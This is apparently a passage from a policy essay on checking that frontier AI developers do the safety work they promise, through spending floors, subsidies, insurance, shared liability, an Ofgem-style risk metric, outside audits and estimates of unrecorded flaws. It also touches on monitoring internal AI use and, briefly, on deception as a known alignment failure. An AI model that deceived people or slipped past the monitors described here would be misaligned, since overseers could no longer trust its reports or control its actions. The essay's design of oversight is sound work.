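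If developers had to publish their safety research, they might keep their newest code out of experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the results less relevant to their newest models. The proposal therefore allows some exceptions, such as code that would reveal a model's design, and lets researchers ask outside auditors for more. Information security would need separate treatment, since publishing the details of a defence could help attackers. The spending floor would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if developers spent it all on capabilities, and would rise if the arrangement worked.

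Gan's results suggest that a regulator can tolerate some error in the size of a floor. The model compares fixed shares of computing chosen in advance with shares chosen by a regulator who already knows how safety research works. Choosing in advance raised the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points where safety work did not advance capabilities, but by up to 5.9 points in the main case where it might. These figures depend on assumed levels of danger, but they support the AI Futures Project's concern about safety research's effect on capabilities.

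The timing of safety spending could also matter. In Gan's main scenario, a constant safety share of about 15% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%, while using more of the safety computing early lowers it to 51% at the same cost to customers. A floor that starts at 5% and rises later would shift safety spending later, unless the trial period ended before AI began to speed up its own development.

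### Paying for part of the work

In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) prefers rewards to mandates, partly because rewards face less political resistance in the United States. Arbel mainly proposes a tax credit for safety research, but also suggests public awards, priority in government purchasing, and a tax reduction for customers who buy certified AI services. Bengio and colleagues mention prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that nobody has yet developed.

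Arbel's model for the tax credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged American drug companies to work on rare diseases. The companies already had plenty of money but little reason to spend it on drugs with few buyers. Regulators approved hundreds of such drugs in the following decades, but the law also gave each approved drug seven years of exclusive sales, so the number of approvals does not show what the tax credit achieved. A clinical trial for a named disease is also much easier to identify than AI safety research.

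The earlier worked example shows when a subsidy buys extra work. A firm that spends x on safety saves 4√x, so without a subsidy it spends 4. The table shows how it responds to several subsidies, in millions of dollars, assuming it cannot relabel any spending.

| Subsidy | Firm's total safety spending | Extra safety spending | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% credit on all safety spending | 6.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
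| 20% credit on spending above 4 | 6.25 | 2.25 | 0.45 |
| Two thirds of all safety spending | 36 | 32 | 24 |
| Ring-fenced payment of 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Ring-fenced payment of 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Almost two thirds of the cost of the ordinary 20% credit (0.8 out of 1.25) pays for work the firm would have done anyway. A credit on the increase alone gets the same extra work for about a third of the cost. But if the government raises the threshold each year to the previous year's spending, the firm gets no credit for keeping its spending at 6.25, so it has less reason to increase spending at all. Fixing the threshold for several years would reduce this problem.

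The firm in this example also responds strongly to the subsidy. If qualified safety researchers are scarce, some of the money will raise their pay without producing more research, at least until more people train for the job.

Publicly funded testing could replace tests that the developer would have run itself, as might happen with government evaluators under the SAFE Act. The public would then get more independent results but not necessarily more testing. Paying for tests that the developer would not have run, such as those with no commercial use, is more likely to increase the total amount of testing.

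Arbel acknowledges that safety research is hard to distinguish from general development and proposes audits. Arbel also argues that developers already have every reason to fund capability research, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would make little economic sense. But a developer could simply claim the subsidy for reliability work it already does.

Awards and certificates do not require paying for hours or equipment, but they reward only what the certifier can observe. Arbel notes that workplaces in a federal safety recognition programme have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. But safer workplaces are more likely to apply, so the difference does not show how much the programme improved safety.

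### Returning unspent safety money

A ring-fenced budget works like a utility's one-way account, because the recipient must return whatever it does not spend on the approved purpose. Applied to a public grant for AI safety, this rule would stop the recipient from profiting from unspent funds, as PG&E did with its maintenance money. It would not guarantee extra safety work, because the firm could use the grant in place of its own money. In the table, a firm that would have spent 4 anyway still spends 4 in total when it receives a ring-fenced payment of 3. With a ring-fenced payment of A, its total spending is the larger of 4 and A, so the payment raises spending only if A exceeds 4.

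The same rule could cover a developer's own money. An AI developer has no regulated customers to repay, so the law could require it to give any unspent money to independent safety researchers. A developer that promised to spend $200 million on safety in a year and spent $150 million would hand over the remaining $50 million, so it would not profit from quietly cutting its safety budget.

The company could still get around the rule in two ways. It could promise only $150 million the following year, so the rule would need a spending floor or a multi-year promise. It could also spend the last $50 million in December on computing power it did not need.

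To discourage waste, the rule could let a developer that completed all its planned work keep a fifth of the saving and carry the rest into the next year's safety budget. If it saved $50 million, it would keep $10 million and carry over $40 million. A developer that had skipped planned work would hand over the full $50 million. The incentive is modest, and someone has to check that the developer did the work properly.

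### When an insurer has reason to inspect

If a developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would have reason to do enough safety work even if nobody inspected its budget. Limited assets and optimism about the risk both weaken that incentive. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that charging a developer for actual damage does not lead to the right decisions if the developer thinks the risk is smaller than society does. They propose that the regulator require a limited trial where necessary, then decide whether to allow a full release. In their model, a large enough trial always produces useful information that everyone can see, so a developer cannot run a weak test unnoticed.

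Insurance is another response to optimism, because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing damage for which it would owe $20 billion, and a safety programme would halve that chance. The table shows what the programme is worth to the developer if premiums equal expected payouts.

| Situation | Yearly gain to the developer |
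|---|---|
| No insurance, and the developer estimates the risk correctly | $100m |
| No insurance, and the developer thinks the risk is 0.1% | $10m |
| Full insurance at a premium that ignores safety work | $0 |
| Full insurance at a premium that reflects 40% of the improvement | $40m |

Insurance weakens a careful developer's incentive to invest in safety unless the insurer can observe all of the resulting improvement, a problem economists call moral hazard. For an overconfident developer, even an imperfect inspection can be better than none.

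In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes a general test in which insurance reduces harm if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. An insurer can inspect the company, vary its premium, set a deductible, require particular safeguards and refuse claims if the company breaks the policy's terms. The risk of a refused claim could make it expensive for a company to secretly cut safety work, though a refusal might also leave victims without compensation.

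Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that did not fund the research, sees the most potential for insurance in rare disasters that harm people other than the customer. Customers and ordinary liability already discourage many smaller product failures. Overconfidence is common in a young industry, and a developer that pays for safety research cannot keep rivals from benefiting. Trout finds little evidence that the largest developers would be unable to pay a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company.

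Existing policies do little to make policyholders guard against such disasters. They almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for each claim. Insurers can also cover a risk without realising it. In the 2010s, several were surprised to find that their ordinary policies covered losses from cyberattacks. Insurers that compete for customers may underprice a risk or accept superficial compliance as proof of safety.

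Trout therefore proposes compulsory insurance only for catastrophic risks, preferably from one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. With only one insurer, a developer could not shop around for a more lenient inspector. The law would also bar pure captives, insurers owned by the single company they cover, because a captive's inspectors would answer to the developer they inspect.

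### Making developers pay for a rival's disaster

Developers might also watch one another if each had to pay for the others' failures. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a developer causes more damage than it can pay for, the other frontier developers should cover the rest, with riskier companies paying larger shares. The proposal is modeled on US state guaranty funds, through which surviving insurers help cover a failed insurer's obligations.

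In the earlier example, a developer with $20 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm would not buy a $500 million safeguard, because it expected to lose only $200 million without it. If it had four rivals of the same size and all five shared liability, each rival could also lose its whole $20 billion, so each would also expect to lose $200 million. All five would gain by paying $100 million each for the safeguard.

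The obvious objection is moral hazard, because a developer might take more risks if its rivals will pay. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible developer pay everything it can before the others pay anything. This leaves its incentive to be careful the same as under ordinary liability, so any improvement has to come from pressure by its rivals, who can apply it only if they can detect hidden cuts to safety work. No developer will readily open its research to competitors, so Friedman suggests agreements on safety practices with outside audits, which could keep trade secrets from rivals, and an exemption from competition law.

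The five developers together could pay only $100 billion of the $200 billion, and doing so would bankrupt all of them. Capping each company's contribution would prevent the bankruptcies but leave more victims unpaid.

American nuclear law has included a similar arrangement since 1975. If an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator must contribute, up to a fixed amount per reactor. No accident has triggered these payments. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise safety standards across the industry. Shared liability may have encouraged them, but the fear that another accident could close all their plants would have done so too. Most operators were regional monopolies at the time, so they had fewer secrets to protect from one another than AI developers do.

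### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

The main objection to insuring catastrophic AI risks is that nobody can price them. Car insurers learn from millions of accidents a year, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and new models may fail in ways that old ones did not. An insurer could also lose more in one event than it had collected in premiums over decades.

Trout accepts that commercial insurers cannot cover human extinction. The argument for insurance is that precautions against large disasters that insurers can pay for should also reduce the risk of worse ones with the same causes. Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government could insure against disasters too large for the market and charge developers premiums based on risk. Those premiums would act as a tax on dangerous activity and could pay for safety work.

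An insurer can also encourage care without knowing the exact probability of an accident. It might charge a developer $200 million a year, with a $50 million discount for passing an inspection. The discount gives the developer a reason to pass even if $200 million is the wrong price. Insurers already sell policies worth billions of dollars to nuclear operators, even though serious reactor accidents are rare.

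Friedman suggests a formula that avoids estimating probabilities by using factors such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. These are fairly easy to obtain, but they mostly measure a developer's size. Two developers of the same size would owe the same share even if one had halved its safety team, so the formula would need to include some measure of safety work to discourage hidden cuts to it.

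Because serious accidents are rare, a premium that is too low can go unnoticed for years, just as a hidden cut to safety work can. Competing insurers might lower their premiums to match. A single mutual insurer would not face that competition, but the developers that owned it would also pay its premiums, so they would have a reason to keep them low.

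## What a regulator could measure

A regulator that wants to know whether a developer did the safety work it planned could measure inputs, activities, condition indicators or outcomes. Inputs are the money, staff and computing power that go into the work, and activities are what people do with them, such as running an evaluation. Condition indicators measure the state of equipment or controls before a failure occurs, and outcomes are the failures themselves. A survey of cracked rails, for example, would have been a condition indicator for Railtrack's network.

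A good measure meets four tests: an outsider can verify it, it rises and falls with the real risk, it is hard to improve without doing useful work, and it reveals an undisclosed cut to safety work before the cut does harm. The table rates 12 candidate measures on these tests. The ratings are inferences from the utility evidence and AI companies' disclosures, because no regulator appears to have collected most of these figures from developers.

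| Type | Measure | Can an outsider verify it? | Does it track risk? | How could a developer game it? | Would it reveal a cut before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Safety share of computing power | Amount yes, purpose only partly | Weakly | Relabel product work | Sometimes |
| Input | Safety staff | Yes, from payroll and interviews | Weakly | Change job titles | Often |
| Input | Safety budget | Partly | Weakly | Relabel costs or overpay | Sometimes |
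| Input | Variance from plan | Yes, if the plan is precise | Moderately | File a modest plan | Yes |
| Activity | Days and computing power per evaluation | Yes, from logs | Moderately | Pad the hours | Yes |
| Activity | Tests skipped or waived | Yes, if the list is fixed beforehand | Moderately | Keep the list short | Yes |
| Activity | Share of training runs and internal uses monitored | Mostly, from computing logs | Fairly well | Use a weak monitor | Yes |
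| Condition | Open findings by age and severity | Yes, for recorded findings | Well for known flaws only | Search less or downgrade severity | Only if testing stays constant |
| Condition | Time to repair | Yes | Moderately | Close findings after superficial repairs | Yes |
| Condition | Results of unannounced security tests | Yes, outsiders run them | Well for the attacks tried | Protect only the usual targets | Yes |
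| Outcome | Incidents | Partly | Directly, but serious ones are rare | Define incidents narrowly | No |
| Outcome | Failures found by outsiders after release | Yes | Moderately | Restrict outsiders' access | Sometimes |

### Comparing the work with the plan

Auditors can check payrolls and computing logs if a developer gives them access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, recommends letting auditors see records of how a developer divides its computing power, read governance records and interview staff. The computing records would show how much computing power a team used, but people could often still disagree about the purpose of the work. Payroll and computing figures are therefore more useful for comparing a developer with its own plan than with other developers.

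The plan has to state quantities before the year begins, which the PG&E settlements never did. It should also state the number of staff days planned for each evaluation, because a developer can shorten every planned test and still complete them all.

A regulator could ask developers to list the tests they skipped. For each one, the developer would record the reason for skipping it, who approved the decision and what assumptions the decision relied on. For example, OpenAI's reason for not retraining GPT-5.5 to excel at dangerous tasks depended on the model's weights staying private. If a security test later showed that thieves could steal the weights, the regulator would know which decision to reopen.

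Monitoring coverage needs a careful definition. Suppose a developer has 1,000 training runs and monitors all but the ten largest, which use 60% of its training computing power. It covers 99% of runs but only 40% of the computing power. Coverage also does not show whether the monitor works. An auditor could test that by planting harmless imitations of bad behaviour and counting how many set off an alarm. A system that covers 90% of the computing power and catches half of the planted cases would catch about 45% of such behaviour, if it were spread evenly across the computing power.

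### How Ofgem puts a value on worn equipment

Utility regulation has a working condition indicator. Ofgem's Network Asset Risk Metric estimates how much harm a network's ageing equipment is likely to cause. For each piece of equipment, the company multiplies the probability of failure by the cost of the consequences, then adds up the results:

Risk = P₁C₁ + P₂C₂ + … + PₙCₙ

Here P is the probability that one item fails, C is the cost if it does, and n is the number of items. Ofgem's *NARM Handbook* (2025) explains the details for the price controls that ran from 2021 to 2026. Companies estimate the probabilities partly from inspections. The cost includes lost supply, deaths and injuries, environmental damage and the company's repairs. Where harm has no market price, as with a death, companies use standard valuations such as those in government guidance. Ofgem expresses the total in "risk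 pounds" because it is a modelled estimate rather than actual money.

The calculation separates the condition of a piece of equipment from its importance. The Energy Networks Association's *CNAIM v3.0 methodology changes explained* (2026), a guide from the network companies' trade body, describes the version for local electricity networks. This version combines a health index, which relates to the probability of failure, with a criticality index for the consequences of failure. A badly worn transformer that serves a few farms may therefore matter less than a slightly worn one that serves a hospital.

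At the start of a price control, Ofgem sets the amount of risk that a company must remove and the money it may spend to do so. The company can change which equipment it repairs as long as it delivers the same total. If it removes less risk than required, Ofgem takes back money in proportion to the shortfall. A company that misses its target by more than 2% for electricity transmission, or 5% for gas networks, must also justify the shortfall. Any part it cannot justify brings a further penalty of 2.5% of the money taken back.

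### A worked case

An imaginary gas distributor has the following plan. All its numbers are invented.

| Equipment | Items in the plan | Yearly chance of failure, before | Yearly chance of failure, after | Cost of one failure | Yearly risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pipe sections | 80 | 2% | 0.5% | £5m | £6m |
| Pressure stations | 50 | 5% | 1% | £1m | £2m |

Replacing one pipe section lowers its expected yearly harm by 1.5% of £5 million, or £75,000, so replacing 80 sections removes £6 million of yearly risk. The whole plan removes £8 million. Ofgem allows £40 million for the plan, or £5 for each £1 of yearly risk removed. Each pipe section costs £375,000.

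Suppose the distributor keeps half of any underspend. The next table compares two ways it could spend £7.5 million less than its allowance, either by finding a cheaper method or by skipping 20 pipe sections without a good reason.

| What the company does | Spending | Risk removed | Final allowance | Penalty | Gain to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the plan at the expected cost | £40m | £8m | £40m | £0 | £0 |
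| Completes the plan more cheaply | £32.5m | £8m | £40m | £0 | £3.75m |
| Skips 20 pipe sections | £32.5m | £6.5m | £32.5m | £0.19m | −£0.19m |

Under an ordinary price cap, the company would have received £3.75 million in either case. With the metric, the company keeps its share of a real saving but returns the money for work it did not do. A one-way account treats both underspends alike.

However, the penalty is very small. The company would gain £3.75 million if Ofgem failed to notice the missing sections and lose about £0.19 million if Ofgem noticed. Skipping the work would therefore be profitable on average unless the chance of discovery was at least 3.75/(3.75 + 0.1875), or about 95%. That chance may be realistic, because companies report on the metric every year and submit a full account at the end. But detection depends on accurate records, so false reporting can defeat the scheme.

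A company could easily improve its score by changing its equipment records. Ofgem lets companies correct errors, but it may investigate if a company changes more than about 0.5% of its records. Ofgem also adjusts the target when equipment wears out faster or slower than forecast for reasons outside the company's control.

### A perfect record, and reasons to doubt it

No company has yet lost money under the metric in a completed price control. Ofgem's *RIIO-1 NOMs Closeout* (2022), a draft assessment under an earlier version of the metric, judged that all 12 gas and electricity transmission and gas distribution networks had met or beaten their targets for 2013 to 2021, within the permitted margins. Ofgem's *Decision on the close out adjustments for RIIO-ED1* (2024) reached the same conclusion about every local electricity distributor for 2015 to 2023. Current News' *Ofgem swings axe at DNO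 allowances* reports that, before the metric, Ofgem cut some electricity distributors' allowances by about £74 million because expected improvements had not happened between 2010 and 2015.

The threat of losing money may have made companies do the work, but easy targets or a lenient model would produce the same record. Ofgem's own figures give some reason for doubt, because the amount of work and the change in risk often did not match. In the table, a positive risk result means the result was better than the target.

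| Network and equipment | Work compared with plan | Risk result compared with target |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Gas Networks, gas mains | +2% | +51% |
| Cadent in London, pressure governors | −82% | +21% |
| National Grid, transformers | −36% | −2% |
| National Grid, overhead line fittings | +23% | −24% |

A company that repairs its most dangerous equipment first can remove more risk with less work, and the metric should encourage this. But Ofgem could not tell how much of the mismatch came from such choices and how much from modelling assumptions or luck. It proposed a wide 10% margin for gas distributors after failing to find a robust way to calculate one.

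Luck can have a large effect on measured results. At the end of the period, the risk on National Grid's electricity network was 36% below its target, but it would have been only about 5% below if equipment had aged as fast as expected. Ofgem gave no credit for the slower ageing.

Ofgem also withdrew the only reward it had proposed, £16.1 million to the Scottish electricity network SP Transmission for removing extra risk. It did so only after another network company, Northern Gas Networks, pointed out that part of the improvement came from partially closing a substation that SP Transmission had planned to replace. The change had saved money, so a reward would have paid for the work twice. Ofgem's *RIIO-1 Network Output Measures (NOMs) Incentive Mechanism for Gas Distribution, Gas Transmission* records the final decision to make no adjustment for any company. The decision was published in November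 2025, more than four years after the price control ended.

Companies had until 31 October 2026 to submit their final reports under the 2021–26 rules, so those rules have yet to produce results. Ofgem has kept the metric for the next period, and its *RIIO-3 Regulatory Instructions and Guidance (RIGs) for Network Asset Risk Metric (NARM)* (2026) tells companies how to report it. The consultancy Reckon (2025) has proposed something similar for water pipes and sewers.

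### An AI version built from open findings

Testers and security staff at AI developers find weaknesses, such as a way around a safeguard or an account with too much access. Each recorded weakness is a finding, which stays open until someone repairs it. A regulator could apply Ofgem's formula to a developer's open findings instead of to pipes. The figures below are invented.

| Open finding | Chance of serious harm within a year | Cost of the harm | Expected yearly harm |
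|---|---|---|---|
| Former contractors can still reach the model's weights | 0.5% | $2,000m | $10m |
| A filter misses one kind of request for help with a weapon | 1% | $500m | $5m |
| Monitoring leaves out one internal computing cluster | 2% | $100m | $2m |

The three findings add up to $17 million of expected harm a year. Suppose the developer promises to repair the first two within 90 days, which would remove $15 million of that harm, and sets aside $3 million in a ring-fenced budget. If it repairs only the filter, it delivers a third of the promised reduction, so it would have to hand over two-thirds of the budget, or $2 million. Counting findings would score repairing the filter and removing the contractors' access equally, although the access problem carries twice the expected harm.

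This indicator would give earlier warning than incident reports, because the total for a developer that stopped making repairs would rise within months, before anyone had exploited a weakness. A regulator could also adapt Ofgem's limit on corrections by having outsiders review the findings whenever a developer downgraded more than a small share of them.

The probabilities are much less reliable than those for pipes, for the same reason that insurers struggle to price AI disasters. If the true chance of theft in the first row were 5% instead of 0.5%, the expected harm would be $100 million and the other two findings would hardly matter. A regulator could use broad severity classes instead of precise probabilities, but it would then have to decide how many moderate findings equal one severe finding.

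Adding up the findings can also understate the danger when an attacker needs several weaknesses at once. Suppose a thief must get past two independent controls, each of which fails 10% of the time, so the thief has a 1% chance of getting past both. If one control breaks completely, the chance rises to 10%, an increase of nine percentage points. Adding the separate findings for the two controls gives an increase of 18 points, but if both controls break, the thief always succeeds, which is an increase of 99 points.

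AI systems also change faster than gas networks. A new attack method could suddenly make open findings more dangerous through no fault of the developer, and a new model could make many of them irrelevant. Ofgem can revise targets within a five-year period and settle the accounts years later. An AI regulator would have to revise targets several times a year, and developers could use each revision to argue for easier ones.

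### Flaws that nobody has recorded

The indicator's most serious problem is that it rewards a developer for not looking for flaws. A gas company usually knows roughly how many pipes it has, but nobody knows how many flaws a model has. In the next example, two developers each have a model with 40 flaws, and Developer B has quietly cut its testing.

| Measure | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
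| Flaws in the model | 40 | 40 |
| Flaws its own testers found | 30 | 12 |
| Flaws it repaired | 24 | 9 |
| Open findings | 6 | 3 |
| Flaws still in the model | 16 | 31 |

Developer B has half as many open findings as Developer A but almost twice as many remaining flaws. If a regulator scored only open findings, B would look safer.

An outside test can reveal cuts in a developer's own testing. Suppose independent testers examine the original version of each model, before any repairs, and find 20 flaws in each. Developer A had already recorded 15 of them (75%), while Developer B had recorded only six (30%). B's low percentage shows that it cut testing, even though its list of open findings is short.

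The same numbers give an estimate of the total. Ecologists estimate an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For flaws, the formula is

estimated total = own findings × outsiders' findings ÷ findings in common

This gives 30 × 20/15 = 40 for Developer A and 12 × 20/6 = 40 for Developer B. The method assumes that the two teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Both assumptions are doubtful. If B's testers and the outsiders used the same tools, the outsiders might find all 12 flaws that B's testers found, and the estimate would be only 12 × 20/12 = 20. A flaw that current methods cannot detect would appear in neither list. The estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, but the share already recorded can still show whether a developer's testing is getting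 worse.

Before the outside test begins, the developer could give the auditor a dated copy of its own list of findings. This would prevent it from falsely claiming afterwards that it already knew what the outsiders found.

### Why research quality resists scoring

None of these measures covers research into problems that may appear only in future models. A regulator can count the researchers and measure their computing power, but experts find it hard to judge whether the research is useful.

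In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models can judge proposals for safety research. They used an AI model to write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Each proposal went to four of the researchers, who scored it from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

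Before the discussions, researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that researchers still held with strong confidence after a discussion. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. The best AI model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the others performed at about chance.

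An official who paid for research according to such scores would often reward the wrong work. Even on these unusually clear pairs, a second researcher would disagree with the first almost a quarter of the time, and the best model would do so 40% of the time. The models also had weaknesses that a developer could exploit. Baig, Joren and Benton report in the full paper, *TASTE*, that swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to.

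The test may understate what careful judges could achieve. A commenter on the online post about *TASTE* calculated that researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and said that the models had used little computing power and could not search the web. A regulator could give a panel several days. Each model's result is also uncertain by roughly ten percentage points because the test used few pairs, and Fable 5 did better with more computing power to think, so later models may well close the gap. But even perfect agreement with experts would show only that a model shared their opinions, and the experts could be wrong about which research will matter.

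Other measures also have problems. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post about a similar test, ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations. Citations arrive after a developer has spent the money, and papers on popular topics get more of them. Work on well-defined failures is easier to score. When Anthropic had AI agents reduce ten known alignment failures, including deception, it could measure how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. But paying only for such results would discourage open-ended research.

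For open-ended research, inputs are the least bad measure. A regulator could check whether named researchers still have the time and computing power the plan promised them, without grading their ideas. Publishing the results, as the AI Futures Project suggests, would let other researchers judge the work over several years.

### Four measures that check one another

A regulator doesn't need all 12 measures in the first table. It needs a few whose weaknesses don't overlap, so that a trick that improves one makes another worse. The best candidates are probably these:

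- Work completed compared with a dated plan, in staff days and computing power, with a list of skipped tests.
- The age of serious open findings, with outsiders deciding which ones are serious.
- The share of outsiders' findings that the developer had already recorded.
- The results of unannounced tests of security and monitoring.

The next table shows how each measure would probably respond to five quiet cuts.

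| Quiet cut | Work against plan | Age of serious findings | Share already recorded | Unannounced tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten evaluations | Falls | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| Delay repairs | Little change | Rises | Little change | May get worse |
| Leave security posts empty | Falls | May rise | Little change | Get worse |
| Monitor fewer internal uses | May fall | Little change | Little change | Get worse |
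| Take computing power from long-term research | Falls | No change | No change | No change |

A developer could pad its staff records to hide shorter evaluations, but its testers would still miss flaws that outsiders found. It could keep the age of its findings low by recording fewer of them, but then the share of outsiders' findings that it had already recorded would fall. Quick, superficial repairs would also lower the age of its findings, but only until outsiders tested the repairs. A developer that cut the work would have to deceive several groups at once to do well on all these measures, which might cost more than doing the work.

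For long-term research, the comparison with the plan is the only protection, and a developer could satisfy it by moving the researchers to product work without changing their job titles. Interviews with the researchers would help, since they would know what they had worked on that year.

The measures are also imprecise. If a developer's testers typically find 75% of what outsiders find, and the outsiders report 20 flaws, chance will often move the figure by ten percentage points in either direction. A regulator could therefore infer little from a fall to 65%, though bad luck would be unlikely to explain a fall to 30%. The regulator would need to allow a margin of about 20 points, much wider than the 2–5% that Ofgem allows, so the measure would miss small cuts. Combining several outside tests would narrow the margin but cost more.

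### How published measures distort effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that rewarding any measure draws effort away from work that nobody measures. Suppose a safety team of ten has five people repairing known flaws and five looking for new kinds of danger. If the regulator publishes the age of open findings and newspapers rank companies by it, the developer may move three people from searching to repairs. This will improve its score but may make its AI less safe. The share of outsiders' findings that the developer had already recorded would reveal some of this, but not if the outsiders also looked only for familiar flaws.

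A regulator could keep part of the measurement unpredictable. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own metrics instead of checking the company's, and that they protect their criteria from gaming. If developers know that outsiders will test security but not when or how, they have to maintain it everywhere. But developers would find it harder to plan for a secret standard, and a regulator could more easily apply it unfairly.

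The regulator could instead keep the figures confidential. Publishing companies' results had no consistent effect on power cuts in Latin America, so the public might lose little. But Northern Gas Networks was able to challenge SP Transmission's reward because Ofgem had published its draft assessment. As a compromise, the regulator could publish the totals and the method, but share details of unfixed weaknesses, which attackers could use, only with officials and auditors.

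Lower stakes would also reduce the distortion. Before 2013, Ofgem used its measures of equipment condition mainly for reporting, and linked them to money only later. An AI regulator could similarly spend the first years responding to bad figures with questions or inspections instead of automatic fines. Developers would then have less reason to manipulate the figures, but also less reason to improve them.

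The objection is strongest against a single published score with a large reward. It is a weaker argument against measuring anything, because developers already shift people and computing power from safety work toward revenue, launch dates and benchmark scores, which are easy to measure. Measuring some safety work would bring part of that effort back. Some of the added effort might come from other safety work instead of from products, so the regulator should compare staff numbers across safety teams and ask why any team shrank while the repair team grew.

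## How audits and reported figures fail, and how to check them

Every measure of safety work depends on someone recording it honestly. A developer has reason to overstate its safety work, and an auditor that wants to keep the developer as a client has reason to accept the inflated figures. An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the firms they audit.

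### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year to measure the factory's air and water pollution. An audit firm could not keep the same client for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for filing inaccurate reports. But factories that reported a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors probably skipped some readings.

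Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 factories in two industrial regions, and the experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010. They picked about half of the factories at random and made four changes:

- A lottery assigned each factory its auditor.
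- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at some of these factories, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the auditors' figures with actual pollution under both systems.

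Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke. Most of the reported readings fell just below the limit, but the colleges found that 59% of readings were above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the factories the lottery had assigned them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

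Pollution was also lower at the factories under the new system. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations below the level at the comparison factories (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). A few very dirty comparison factories account for part of this difference. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

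Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in less than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Factories seem to have cleaned up where an honest report would have led to a severe punishment. If the same holds for AI, better audits will change developers' behaviour only when a bad report has consequences for them.

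### Six clients instead of 473

The experiment could not show how much each of the four changes contributed, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would do little alone. Without repeat readings, for example, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass part of it back to the client. The pollution auditors reported rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus helped.

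The central pool would be the easiest part to copy for AI. Developers could pay a levy based on their size, and the pool would pay auditors a fee fixed in advance. Repeat checks and accuracy bonuses would suit questions with a definite answer, such as payroll headcount or a test score that a second team can reproduce. They would be less useful for judgments such as whether a security team is large enough, because two honest auditors could disagree.

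Random assignment of auditors is harder to copy for AI. Only six companies signed the White House Accord, and few organisations know enough to audit them. Some of those organisations will already have worked for the developer they would audit. An auditor might also need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's books. A lottery every three years might work for AI, but only if several qualified auditors had no conflict of interest.

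Yet having so few clients also makes assignment more valuable. Suppose an auditor has k clients, each worth the same profit, and one of them will dismiss it for an unfavourable report. If the auditor is honest, it keeps k − 1 clients. If it hides the problem, there is a 20% chance that a repeat check exposes it and it loses its licence and every client, so it expects to keep 0.8k. Honesty pays better when

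k − 1 > 0.8k, or k > 5

The auditor would therefore need all six signatories as clients for honesty to be more profitable. If developers could not dismiss their auditors, an honest auditor would keep all its clients, and honesty would be more profitable for an auditor of any size unless a developer offered a bribe.

Reputation offers some protection, since a large auditor has more business to lose in a scandal. Duflo and colleagues doubt that this is enough without oversight. They cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

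### Sewage samples at Southern Water

Some regulators let firms report their own results. Since 2009, English sewage companies have taken many of the official samples of their own treated wastewater, a job the Environment Agency used to do. Ofwat used the results to decide financial penalties.

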